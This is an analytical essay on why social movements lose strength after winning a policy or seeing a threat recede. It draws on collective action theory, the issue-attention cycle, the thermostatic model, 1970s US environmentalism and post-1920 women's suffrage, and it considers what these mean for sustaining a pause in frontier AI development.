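# How advocacy movements lose strength after a policy win or a receding threat, and what this means for an AI pause

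## What it means for a movement to demobilize

Advocacy movements often lose members, donors and press attention soon after they win a law, or once the danger that brought people together seems to have passed. Social scientists call this demobilization, a sustained fall in a movement's active members, money, protest and political pressure. It matters to people who campaign on artificial intelligence (AI) because, if they won a pause in frontier AI development, few of them might still be pressing for it two years later. An AI pause is a temporary halt to, or binding limit on, the development of systems more capable than today's best. Companies could adopt one voluntarily, or governments could impose one, alone or by treaty. No AI pause is in force in December 2026, so the evidence has to come from other movements that won something or saw their danger recede.

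Scholars have better theories of how movements begin than of how they end. Ruud Koopmans, who studies protest waves, called the explanation of protest decline "perhaps the weakest chain in social movement theory and research", a judgement that the political scientist Christian Davenport endorses in *Killing Social Movements from the Outside or the Inside* (2014). This is partly because researchers prefer to study movements that achieved something remarkable, as *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* points out. The data are also hard to get, because a proper study needs records of who took part, what they said and felt, and what the government did to them, before, during and after the decline. It is therefore safer to treat the mechanisms below as possibilities to check in each case than as laws.

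### Movements, organizations and coalitions

In *Power in Movement*, Tarrow (2016) defines a social movement as a collective challenge that people with common purposes and a sense of solidarity sustain against elites, opponents or authorities. A riot is usually not a movement because the people in it cannot sustain the challenge. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) instead define a movement as a set of opinions in a population that favors some social change, and they reserve the term "movement organization" for the formal groups that try to bring the change about. In the American civil rights movement, the opinion was a widely held preference for justice for Black Americans, and the organizations included the NAACP, the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

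These definitions lead to different conclusions about decline. Suppose every group closed and the marches stopped, but most people still favored the cause. The movement would be over by Tarrow's definition, but by McCarthy and Zald's it would still exist, without any organization to act for it. A policy win needs defenders who act on their opinions, so Tarrow's definition is more useful for judging whether a movement can keep what it has gained.

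In a coalition, separate organizations pool resources for a campaign, and they often disperse when it ends. Tarrow thinks that coalitions for reform are usually too brief, too divided and too dependent on passing opportunities to give a reform lasting support once the fear of disorder fades. In a coalition for an AI pause, people who fear human extinction might campaign beside people who fear for their jobs, and a pause that satisfied one group could leave the other with little reason to stay.

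### What can fall, and how to measure it

A movement's strength has at least four parts, and each can decline without the others.

| What can fall | Common measures | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Active members | Attendance, volunteering, counts of protest events | Dues-payers who never attend can keep the rolls long |
| Money | Yearly income, number of donors, paid staff | One large grant can hide the loss of many small donors |
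| Public attention | News stories, polls on the country's most important problem | Quiet lobbying rarely makes the news |
| Access to officials | Meetings, invitations to testify, seats on advisory bodies | Officials can listen politely and change nothing |

The women's movement shows how far visible protest and policy influence can diverge. Researchers have traced its rise and fall through the index of the *New York Times* in the United States and through *The Times* in Britain. But in 1976 activists in Australia's Women's Electoral Lobby were already complaining that journalists thought the movement was over because women were no longer in the streets with placards. According to the Australian National University's *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, the new women's movement was then only beginning to influence policy in many places. The same research project concludes that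 feminist gains inside the Australian government later proved precarious without visible activism outside it. Access to government may therefore be a lagging indicator that holds up for some years after protests fade and then falls too.

In *Killing Social Movements from the Outside or the Inside*, Davenport includes a kind of decline that none of the four measures would catch, a fundamental shift in an organization's ideas away from its original claim. A group could keep its staff and budget but stop asking for what it was founded to get. Davenport also counts as demobilization the closure or major alteration of the organization, the departure of its members (especially core members), and a sharp drop in protest.

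### The collective action problem

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the standard explanation for why people who want a policy, and benefit from it, leave its defense to others. It argues that unless a group is small, or has some way to compel or reward its members individually, rational and self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), uses the example of a tariff that raises the price of a crop. Every farmer who grows the crop gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing to the farm organization that lobbied for the tariff, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes.

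Suppose contributing costs a person *c* and raises the chance of winning a benefit by *p*, and the benefit is worth *b* to her. If she weighs only her own gain, she contributes when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. For example, if the tariff is worth $1,000 a year to a farmer and $50 in dues raises its chances by one in a million, her expected gain from paying the dues is a tenth of a cent a year.

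A win makes the free rider problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* divides the free rider's reasoning into two cases. If the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's payment will not make it adequate, and if the supply is adequate, she can enjoy it without paying. Winning moves supporters from the first case to the second. Before the law passes, organizers can appeal to supporters' desire for something they lack, but afterwards supporters already have it. In the algebra, *p* now stands for the amount by which a contribution lowers the chance of losing the law, and it cannot exceed that chance. A supporter who thinks repeal is a remote possibility will therefore expect her money to achieve almost nothing.

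The losers of a policy fight are often in a better position to organize than the winners. When they organize to reverse, weaken or contain the policy, scholars call it countermobilization. Olson observed that if an industry has only two large firms, each gets so much of the benefit of lobbying that it may profit from lobbying alone. An AI pause would similarly put much of the cost on a handful of developers with a great deal of money at stake, while its benefits, if its supporters are right about the danger, would be spread over everyone.

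Large groups do organize, and Olson's explanation was the "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. Labor unions have made membership a condition of employment, American farm organizations have collected dues through the cooperatives and insurance companies tied to them, and professional associations offer journals and referrals. For social movements, McCarthy and Zald pointed to paid careers, anything that makes taking part easier, and outside supporters who do not themselves stand to benefit. They cite the older Americans who lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance program. A group created by the AFL-CIO labor federation organized them, and only after the legislation was before Congress. Outside funders can build an organization quickly, and presumably they can also withdraw their money quickly when they decide that the job is done.

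Olson acknowledged that his theory gave little insight into charitable and religious lobbies, or into people who work for lost causes. In a footnote about utopian movements, he also allowed that if the expected benefit is enormous, even a minuscule increase in its probability could be worth an individual's share of the cost. Someone who believes that unchecked AI development could kill everyone may therefore find that *p* × *b* exceeds *c* even when *p* is tiny, and may join without any selective incentive. She has less reason to stay if a pause convinces her that the catastrophe will not happen.

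Support that requires little of people tends to outlast support that requires a sacrifice. Olson borrowed an illustration from Samuel Johnson, who thought the English of the eighteenth century would have voted twenty to one to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings to do it. Movement organizations depend on people's contributions, which can fall even while opinion polls still show support for the cause.

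### Threat and opportunity

Self-interest aside, people need a reason to act now rather than later. Researchers usually group these reasons into threat and political opportunity. Threat is the harm people expect to suffer if they do nothing. Political opportunity is the set of conditions that make success look more likely. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida, 2019) lists the main ones as conflict among elites, access to institutions, shifting electoral alignments and a decline in repression. Both threat and opportunity work through perception, so an opportunity that nobody notices won't mobilize anyone, and presumably neither will a threat that people have stopped thinking about.

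A policy win may raise opportunity by putting sympathetic officials in charge, while also leading supporters to conclude that the threat has gone. The sociologist Charles Tilly held that a given amount of threat produces more collective action than the same amount of opportunity. If he was right, a movement that gains as much opportunity as it loses threat will usually shrink. This is directly relevant to the decline of protest against the Iraq war after 2008. However, Tarrow reports that Jai Kwan Jung reanalyzed European protest data and found that political opportunity helped to explain why protest cycles began but had no detectable relationship to protest while they were winding down. So movements probably don't decline simply because the conditions that started them have reversed.

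### How movements shrink

Movements decline through success, failure, absorption into institutions, repression, exhaustion and internal splits. Success is most common when the goal is narrow and local. Christiansen (2024), in *Four Stages of Social Movements*, gives the example of residents who organize to stop an airport. Failure can mean that the movement doesn't reach its goal or that its organization breaks down. The hostile form of absorption is co-optation, in which leaders come to identify more with the authorities than with their own members. There is also a friendlier form, in which the mainstream adopts the movement's aims. Christiansen cites American labor unions as an example, since federal law now guarantees most collective bargaining. American authorities used repression against the radical student and antiwar groups of the late 1960s, spying on and jailing their members, and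 many of the groups broke up.

Students for a Democratic Society, the largest student group, shows why it is hard to assign a movement to one category. Its success made it grow very fast, which strained a structure that let everyone take part in decisions. A faction tied to another party also gained power inside it while the government applied pressure from outside. In *How Social Movements Die*, Davenport argues that internal and external causes generally interact in this way, as activists try to recruit and prepare people for what they expect the state to do and the state tries to stop them.

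Exhaustion also leads to splits. In Tarrow's account, street protest is exhilarating at first and then becomes tiring, risky and quarrelsome. People on the edge of the movement, who tend to be more moderate, leave first, so the average participant becomes more militant. Leaders then have to choose between softening their demands to win back supporters and hardening them to keep the activists who remain, and either choice drives some people away.

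How much fatigue contributes to demobilization is disputed. Meyer's *How to Save the World*, a study of campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that explanations based on fatigue or natural cycles of concern overlook the role of governments. In his account, mobilization falls when political institutions appear able to manage a problem, even if they haven't solved it. Reopened arms talks or a calmer speech from the president may be enough to make a mass campaign seem less necessary. Organizers who blame fatigue would pace their volunteers, whereas those who accept Meyer's view would focus on showing the public how much remains undone.

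### A policy win and a receding danger

A movement can decline after a policy win or after the danger it opposes recedes. In a policy win, officials adopt some of what the movement asked for, such as a law, a treaty, or a court ruling. A danger recedes when the expected harm comes to seem less likely or less near, which can happen without any new policy, as when a war winds down or companies stop ordering the reactors that people had organized against. After a win, a supporter may leave because she believes someone is now dealing with the danger, even if she still thinks it is serious. If the danger has receded, she may doubt that there is anything left to deal with, and an appeal to defend the law will not persuade her.

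A danger can also fade from public attention without getting smaller. The Doomsday Clock, a symbolic gauge of the risk of global catastrophe, stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 90 seconds in August 2023. That month a peace group marched on the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Meyer could make out no more than a couple of dozen people in photographs of the march.

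A policy win and a receding threat often come together, as they did with nuclear testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed a large international movement against testing. It ended atmospheric tests by the countries that joined, and with them the fallout that had frightened people. Meyer notes that the number of tests then rose because testing moved underground. The arms race continued with much less opposition. An AI pause could combine a win and a receding threat in a similar way. If it worked, the public would stop seeing startling new systems, and the absence of alarming news would look like evidence that the alarm had been overdone.

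### When decline does harm

Demobilization is sometimes harmless. Residents who opposed an airport can disband and lose nothing once the authorities have abandoned it and sold the land. Such a win needs little enforcement, because the authorities would have to start over to undo it.

Other wins need constant defense. In May 1968, French students set off a revolt that spread to a general strike and shook Charles de Gaulle's government. That autumn the government introduced a major reform of higher education, based on participation, multidisciplinary study and self-government for universities. Tarrow doubts that such a reform could have happened without the upheaval. But by September only a few students were still in the streets, the movement had split, and the public was tired of disorder. Educational interest groups and a conservative government took the initiative and scaled the reform back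 until it had little force. The students had no plan of their own for the universities, so demobilization doesn't fully explain the outcome. Still, nobody who wanted the stronger version had any leverage left while officials were settling the details.

A pause in AI development would resemble the French reform more than the airport. Officials would have to define which systems it covered, check that developers complied, and decide what to do about countries that stayed outside it. Developers would keep most of the staff and hardware they needed to start again. And because a pause is temporary, it would eventually have to be renewed or lapse, whether or not its supporters were still organized.

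## American environmental concern after 1970: how public attention rises and fades

The American environmental movement won its main federal laws between 1970 and 1972, and public concern was falling before the last of them passed. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs used the movement to illustrate a theory of why the public loses interest in problems that remain unsolved. The case is also relevant to a later theory by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, in which people ask for less government action once they see they have received some.

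### Earth Day and the laws of 1970 to 1972

Concern about pollution rose quickly in the late 1960s. In 1965, 28 percent of Americans told pollsters that air pollution in their area was very or somewhat serious compared with other parts of the country. By 1970, 69 percent did, and the share for water pollution had risen from 35 to 74 percent. Layzer and Rinfret (2019), in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*, point out that pollution had not suddenly worsened, and that some kinds were diminishing, partly because cities had banned garbage burning. They credit a change in how people understood the problem, which began with Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* in 1962. In 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and a polluted river caught fire in Cleveland. If concern can rise without a matching increase in pollution, it can presumably also fall without a matching decrease.

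Public attention to the environment peaked with Earth Day, on April 22, 1970. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin conceived it as a teach-in and hired a 25-year-old law student, Denis Hayes, to organize it on a budget of $125,000. *Time* magazine estimated that 20 million people took part. The Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and other established conservation groups played little or no role, and its scale surprised them. So many of the participants probably belonged to no organization that could call on them again.

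Neither major candidate had campaigned on the environment in 1968, but by 1970 President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, his likely opponent in the next election, were trying to outdo each other on it. Nixon sent Congress a plan for an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on July 9, and the agency opened on December 2. A study group under the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had accused Muskie of weakness on air pollution, and Muskie's subcommittee drafted a much stricter bill than Nixon's. The Senate passed it 73 to 0. The Clean Air Act, which Nixon signed on December 31, provided for national air quality standards and required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90 percent by 1975. The Clean Water Act followed in October 1972, when Congress overrode Nixon's veto by wide margins.

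The design of these laws affected what their supporters could do later. A 1967 air pollution law had no deadlines or penalties, and by 1970 no state had established a complete set of standards for any pollutant. The new laws set strict deadlines and let citizens sue polluters, or the EPA if it failed to do something the law required. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff and a lawyer, which a movement can still supply after most of its supporters have stopped taking part.

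Business and conservative groups organized against both laws. Layzer and Rinfret judge that these groups have had little success in weakening the laws, because environmentalists have managed to alert the public to the attacks and rally it against them. Evidently, public concern didn't have to stay at its 1970 level to protect the laws, as long as somebody was watching for attacks and could rally the public again.

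### What fell after 1970 and what did not

The share of Americans who named pollution or ecology among the country's most important domestic problems rose from 1 percent in May 1969 to 25 percent two years later. It began to decline at about that time. Harris polls asked people for the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to do something about, and Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes a sharp drop in mentions of pollution and ecology after 1970. The article attributes the drop to the growing importance of other issues and to people's tendency to answer such questions with whatever dominates the news. Apart from the occasional oil spill, environmental problems had received no prominent coverage since 1972.

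The movement also lost committed supporters. In a dissertation based on national samples from 1968, 1970 and 1972, Hornback classed 16.6 percent of the public as leaning toward the movement in 1970 and only 9.8 percent in 1972. The share leaning against it slipped from 13.0 to 12.3 percent. The movement therefore lost about two-fifths of its base in two years, and its opponents came to outnumber its supporters even though their own share had not grown. Hornback found no sign of a broad national consensus even in 1970, so the near-unanimous votes in Congress made the country look more united than it was.

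Approval of environmental protection held up much better. Researchers distinguish an issue's salience, meaning how important people consider it compared with other issues, from the side they take on it. Bowman (1996), in *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day*, uses Robert Cameron Mitchell's similar distinction between the salience of an opinion and its strength. When Gallup asked Americans to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, they chose the environment by 61 to 28 percent in 1984, 71 to 19 in 1990 and 67 to 28 in 2000. Yet in a January 1996 Roper poll, only 12 percent listed air and water pollution among the problems that most concerned them, compared with 47 percent for crime. Resources' *Public opinion on the environment* reports that concern had become universal but most people had turned their attention elsewhere.

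In 2001, around the 31st anniversary of Earth Day, Dunlap and Saad reported in *Only One in Four Americans Are Anxious About the Environment* that most Americans sympathized with the environmental movement but lacked the alarm that might spur them to major action. This combination is difficult for organizers, and Dunlap and Saad doubted that they could mobilize the country even for a car-free day.

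Environmental concern recovered after its decline in the 1970s. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed national trend data and found that support for environmental protection had persisted and then risen substantially. Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh (1994), in *Surging Environmentalism*, used 8,311 survey responses from 1980 to 1990 to test whether concern grew because younger, greener generations were replacing older ones. Generational replacement accounted for some of the growth, but a shift among people of all ages, including those who had lived through Earth Day, accounted for more.

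### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs argued that public interest in most domestic problems passes through five stages that depend more on the public's appetite than on the problem itself. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists but few people besides its victims pay attention. A striking event then leads to a stage of "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are frightened by the problem but confident that society can soon fix it. Earth Day belongs to this second stage.

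The third stage begins when people realize what they would have to give up for a solution. One hard choice in Time's *The Rise of Anti-Ecology* was whether a town in recession could drive out polluting plants when it badly needed the jobs. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines. Simonpoli (2023), a student guide to the theory, explains that some people become discouraged, some see their own position threatened and prefer not to think about the problem, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage and competing for the same attention. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with brief returns of interest.

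Downs didn't expect every issue to follow this course. The likely candidates have three features:

- Most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, so daily life doesn't keep reminding them of it.
- The arrangements that cause the suffering also bring significant benefits to a majority, or to a powerful minority.
- The problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. News has to compete with other entertainment.

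Pollution doesn't fit the first of these well, since it affects nearly everyone. Downs therefore predicted that interest in the environment would fade more slowly than interest in most issues. He also thought pollution was more visible and threatening than most social problems, and that the public could blame much of it on a small group of villains. Polls only partly support his prediction. Salience fell within about two years, which is not slow, but approval lasted for decades and concern later revived.

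Downs also argued that attention to an issue doesn't fall all the way back to where it started. The agencies and programs that government creates during the enthusiastic stage usually survive it, and they keep working on the problem when few people are paying attention. Problems that have been through the cycle, Downs wrote, "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than those the public has yet to discover. This suggests that a movement should use the peak of public attention to win things that will last after attention fades, such as an agency with its own staff or a right to sue.

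### Tests of the cycle

Downs based the theory on his own impressions and didn't measure attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in the structure of the federal government. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created an organization, abolished one, or replaced one with another. They sorted the events by policy area and decade and compared them with 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the most important problem facing the country.

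Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. The environment was the most concentrated, with 67 percent of its events in the 1970s, though that is only 22 of 33 events. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the twelve areas that the polls covered, and in the following decade in four more, including the environment. A movement may therefore have its most productive years in Washington after its popularity has begun to fall, as environmentalists did when Congress passed the Clean Water Act.

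Peters and Hogwood's findings also supported Downs's account of what lasts after the peak. In the areas where they could make the comparison, such as defense and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. Governments also tended to replace organizations instead of just closing them. In commerce, for instance, replacements rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as officials reworked what the New Deal had created. But the peak for the environment came in the last decade of the data, so the study couldn't show what happened to environmental agencies afterwards. Reorganizing an agency can also weaken it, which a count of reorganizations wouldn't reveal.

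Their article points out that Downs never made clear whether the public realizes the costs before or after the government acts, which matters for any movement with a recent win. If the cost puts people off before a law passes, the movement may get nothing. If the law comes first, then by the time enthusiasm fades the program has a budget, as well as employees and clients with a stake in it, and opponents have to dismantle an existing program.

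Some issues don't follow a regular cycle. In Peters and Hogwood's data, natural resources peaked in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, with a long trough between. Education had a larger share of its total activity in the 1970s than in any earlier decade, with no decline along the way. Peters and Hogwood also excluded crises such as the Second World War, where attention is unlikely to have faded because the public got bored. Decades are also a coarse unit for studying attention that can come and go in two years.

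Other issues never reach the second stage of Downs's cycle. Nisbet (2006) tried to explain why plant biotechnology had caused so much less controversy in the United States than in the rest of the world, even though environmentalists hoped that a major media controversy would reduce the industry's power. The political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone describe a more linear path, in which rising attention leads to lasting government action, as it did with tobacco and vaccines. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013), a post on a college course blog, suggests that their last step may be where Downs's cycle begins. That would be hard to rule out, because Downs's theory gives no timetable. It describes a common pattern, but placing an issue in the fourth stage only restates that interest is falling. Campaigners can't use the theory to predict when interest will fall or how far.

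### The thermostatic model

Wlezien offers a different reason for falling demand, which is that people have got some of what they wanted. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public's demand for more policy is the gap between the amount it prefers and the amount it has:

R = P* − P

Here R is the demand for more policy, P* is the public's preferred level of policy and P is the current level. The public wants more policy when R is positive and less when R is negative. It behaves like a thermostat, in that it stops asking for more policy as P approaches P*.

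Suppose the public's preferred level of environmental regulation is 70 on some scale and the current level, P, is 40. The gap between them, R, is 30, and politicians face strong demand for action. They pass a law that raises P to 65, which reduces R to 5. A pollster who asks whether the government should do more will now find that support has fallen sharply, even though nobody has changed their mind about the goal.

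P* can also change, most obviously when people come to see the danger as smaller. A policy win raises P and a receding threat lowers P*, and either can reduce R.

| Situation | Preferred level (P*) | Current level (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| The law passes | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| No law, but the danger seems smaller | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| The law passes and the danger seems smaller | 45 | 65 | −20 |
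| Opponents later weaken the law | 70 | 50 | 20 |

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. Each year, pollsters had asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little", then compared yearly changes in this net figure with changes in the money Congress had appropriated, adjusted for inflation.

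Public opinion on defense fit the theory closely. When appropriations rose by 1 percent, net support for more spending fell by about 2.7 points, other things being equal. Fear of the Soviet Union had the opposite effect, raising the level of spending people preferred. The response for social programs was far weaker, about 0.18 points for each 1 percent rise in total social spending. For the environment specifically, Wlezien found no detectable response to appropriations. The estimate was −0.01 with a standard error of 0.08, which does not support the theory but is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

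The thermostatic model therefore can't fully account for the fall in environmental concern after 1970. The fall followed a large increase in policy, as the model predicts, but this timing fits Downs's theory equally well, and Wlezien's data start too late to decide between them. The model fits the 1980s better. Wlezien suggests that people who couldn't have followed the budget for any one program may still have noticed that President Ronald Reagan was cutting social programs in general, which would raise support for more spending on all of them. The growth of environmental groups under presidents hostile to their cause also fits the model. Policy was not the only influence, though, since public optimism about the economy also raised support for social spending.

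Another of his results is closer to Downs's account. When fear of the Soviet Union made the public want more defense spending, support for social spending, including environmental spending, fell. Changes in support for social spending had no such effect on support for defense. Demand for environmental policy could therefore fall because of events unrelated to the environment.

### Reading polls after a win

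A question about whether the government should "do more" measures R, and R alone can't show whether a movement is losing support for its goals. In the table, the public that has just won a law and the public that no longer sees much danger both have an R of 5. The first would object to repealing the law, but the second might not. To tell them apart, pollsters have to ask about P* more directly, such as whether people want to keep the law or would accept a weaker one.

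Comparisons over long periods have the same problem. The share of Americans who rated efforts to restore and improve the environment as "very important" fell from 63 percent in 1971 to 39 percent in 2013, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Earth Day 2013* (2013), which took the drop as a sign that Earth Day might be dying. But someone who sees cleaner rivers than in 1971 could reasonably think restoring them is less urgent and still oppose any return to the old rules.

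Demand may also fall before a law has achieved anything. Wlezien found that the public responded to appropriations and showed no separate response to the spending that followed. If regulation works similarly, which he didn't test, pressure would ease when the president signed the bill. Nixon signed the Clean Air Act more than four years before carmakers had to meet its 1975 deadline. Demand for an AI pause could drop on the day it was announced, while officials were still writing the definitions and hiring inspectors. If the danger also came to seem smaller, the public would want the restrictions loosened, as in the fourth row of the table.

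The last row is somewhat encouraging for a movement, because demand recovers after opponents weaken the law. But the recovery depends on people noticing the change, which is an assumption of the model.

### Where the model fails

Wlezien found that the thermostat didn't work well for spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration. He argued that these areas matter less to most Americans, who therefore take in little information about them. He also found that better-educated people responded more to changes in social spending, whereas people at all levels of education responded to changes in defense spending.

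The model doesn't require people to know much about policy. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien's co-author Stuart Soroka accepts that much of the public is poorly informed, but says that overall opinion still often responds sensibly to policy changes. People do need some sign that policy has changed, and some policies are hard to notice. Christopher Ellis and Christopher Faricy found that the public becomes more conservative when the government spends more on direct benefits such as Medicare, but, as Washington Monthly reports, tax breaks don't have the same effect. A quiet change in how officials enforce a rule would probably be even harder to notice. Opponents who want to weaken a law without prompting its supporters to mobilize again therefore have good reason to change budgets and technical guidance rather than the statute.

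Symbolic laws cause the opposite error, because people think policy has changed more than it has. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued that political elites arouse public anxiety in order to quell it, an idea that Cahn discusses alongside Downs's cycle. In the model, people respond to the level of policy they perceive. Suppose a law with an impressive title raises the perceived level from 40 to 65 but the real level only to 45. Demand falls to 5, just as it would after a strong law, although real policy is still 25 points below what the public wants.

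Public concern doesn't always fade after a law passes. After Congress passed a weak air pollution law in 1967, the share of Americans who called air pollution in their area serious kept rising, from 53 percent that year to 69 percent in 1970. People could see and smell the pollution, and Nader's researchers were publicizing the law's failures. The public would have a much harder time judging whether AI developers were complying with a pause, since most of the evidence would be inside the developers' data centers.

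## Women's suffrage after 1920: a movement that survived in small organizations

American suffragists won their main demand in August 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote throughout the country. Unlike the environmental laws of the 1970s, the vote was largely a means of getting other things, and its value depended on whether politicians believed that women would vote as a bloc. Politicians believed this for a few years, but within a decade the mass movement had disappeared and Congress had let the first big law won by women's organizations lapse. A few small groups carried on, including the National Woman's Party, from which the sociologist Verta Taylor later developed her theory of how movements survive hostile periods.

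### From several million members to 100,000

Cobble (2009), in *Women and Politics, 1920-70*, reports that the largest suffrage organization, Carrie Chapman Catt's National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA), disbanded after the victory and that many of its members joined the new League of Women Voters. However, in her introduction to Schipper (1986), *Papers of the League of Women Voters, 1918-1974*, the historian Susan Ware puts NAWSA's membership at several million and the League's at barely 100,000. Even if "several million" meant only two million, no more than one NAWSA member in twenty joined the League.

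The comparison probably exaggerates the loss of committed people. NAWSA was a federation that women joined through state and local societies, and many may never have done much beyond joining. Still, Olson's theory of collective action would predict a large drop in membership, since women now had the vote whether or not they paid dues.

The League also asked a lot of its members. Its first convention chose 69 items for action. The League took up a cause only after members had studied it and broadly agreed, and it needed twelve years to endorse American entry into the League of Nations. Some state leagues existed mainly on paper. When Belle Sherwin became president in 1924, membership was shrinking and conservative groups were accusing the League of radicalism.

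The campaign for the vote had united women who disagreed about other things. Alice Paul, who led the National Woman's Party, wanted an Equal Rights Amendment to ban legal discrimination by sex. The League opposed the amendment because it would have threatened laws that protected women workers, such as limits on their working hours. Schipper's guide describes the two positions as beyond compromise.

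After the amendment passed, many women still needed it enforced. *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups*, a study of the 1920 election and its aftermath, points out that the amendment mostly enfranchised white women born in the United States, because voter suppression laws still kept others from the polls. NAWSA, which won the amendment, had discouraged Black women's organizations from joining because it feared alienating white suffragists in the South. The women who most needed a national organization to defend their right to vote had therefore never had a secure place in NAWSA.

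### The Sheppard-Towner Act

The women's organizations made federal help for mothers and infants their first goal after suffrage. The Children's Bureau, a federal agency, had found that one in six babies died in their first year in families earning less than $450 annually, compared with one in sixteen in families earning about $1,250. Jeannette Rankin, the first woman in Congress, introduced a bill in 1918, but it made little progress until women had the vote. The version that passed in 1921, the Sheppard-Towner Act, gave the states money for visiting nurses, consultation centers and advice on pregnancy and infant care. The program was cheap, at $1.48 million in the first year and $1.24 million in each of the next five.

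Lemons (1969), in *The Sheppard-Towner Act*, identifies fear of punishment at the polls as a principal reason Congress passed the act. Nobody knew how women would vote, and suffragists had promised for years to clean up politics. The League helped set up the Women's Joint Congressional Committee, which coordinated lobbying for nearly two dozen organizations and claimed to speak for 20 million members. Its subcommittee on the bill interviewed fifty members of Congress a day. The chairman of the House committee considering the bill opposed women's suffrage and refused for months to hold hearings. He gave way after prominent Republican women warned President Warren Harding that the delay was alienating women. The Senate passed the bill by 63 to 7 and the House by 279 to 39. Senator William Kenyon, who supported it, thought his colleagues would have voted it down in a secret ballot.

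In 1922, Governor Nathan Miller of New York refused to let his state join the program, which would have cost it $75,000, but signed a bill to spend $125,000 on a hog barn at the state fairgrounds. Twenty-eight women's organizations campaigned for the program, and their allies criticized the spending on the barn. Miller lost the next election to Al Smith, who got the program through the legislature in 1923. Miller's defeat doesn't prove that women's votes decided the election, but a nervous legislator could easily have thought they did.

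Congress had authorized the money only until June 30, 1927. When supporters asked for an extension in 1926, the House agreed by 218 to 44, but opponents blocked the bill in the Senate for almost eight months. Supporters finally accepted a compromise that funded the program for two more years and repealed the law itself in June 1929. They hoped the political climate would be better by then, but it wasn't. President Herbert Hoover endorsed a new bill without pressing for it, so the program ended.

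Because the program had an expiry date, a determined minority could end it just by delaying a vote, whereas repealing a permanent program would have required majorities in both houses. Opponents of a temporary AI pause would have the same advantage each time it came up for renewal.

By the end, forty-five states had taken part, and the infant death rate had fallen from 75 to 64 per thousand births, though other health improvements may account for some of the decline. Most states kept some kind of program after 1929, but only sixteen matched or exceeded the previous total funding, and several ended their programs during the Depression.

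### Why the women's lobby lost its power

In *Votes without leverage*, the political scientist Anna Harvey (1998) asks why women's organizations were winning less during the 1920s even though women's votes mattered more and more to the parties. She argues that the cause was how the organizations had developed before 1920. Because women couldn't vote, their leaders had good reason to put their resources into winning suffrage. Once they had it, they needed time to rebuild their organizations to deliver votes for a wider set of policies. The Republicans and Democrats already knew how to mobilize voters, and they reached women first. A legislator who wanted women's votes could then get them through the party and no longer had to make concessions to the women's lobby. In Harvey's account, this lasted until the parties became much weaker at mobilizing voters in the 1960s.

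Several facts fit this explanation. By the end of the 1920s, women in politics regularly complained that their lobbying organizations did no electoral work, according to Harvey's earlier article, *The Political Consequences of Suffrage Exclusion*. The parties also took control of the women inside them. They first invited leading suffragists in, then replaced those who proved too independent with more compliant women, according to Freeman's (1998) *Why Woman Suffrage Didn't "Fail"*, a review of Kristi Andersen's book *After Suffrage*. Women also voted in significantly larger numbers in 1928, a year before Sheppard-Towner lapsed, which would be odd timing if the program had died simply because women didn't vote.

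Opposition from doctors can't by itself explain why the same cause won in 1921 and lost in 1929. The American Medical Association (AMA) called the program an "imported socialistic scheme" and fought it throughout the decade, but it already opposed the bill when Congress passed it by huge margins. The hearing record, *Protection of Maternity*, shows that the AMA's journal had condemned the bill in February 1921, reversing an earlier position in favor.

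The opposition did become stronger in between. It had recently defeated a proposed constitutional amendment on child labor. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society that supported the bill in 1921, had changed sides by the renewal fight. A group of former anti-suffragists supplied a 36-page petition that described the whole program as a communist plot, and a senator read it into the *Congressional Record*. Such countermobilization often follows a win, and it probably mattered more here because legislators had become less afraid of women voters.

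Another possible explanation is that the country became more conservative. This is somewhat plausible, because Congress restored federal money for mothers and infants in the Social Security Act of 1935, decades before Harvey thinks women's organizations recovered their leverage. A friendly government could evidently fund the policy without fearing a women's voting bloc. However, the Congress of 1921 was hardly radical, and it still passed the law.

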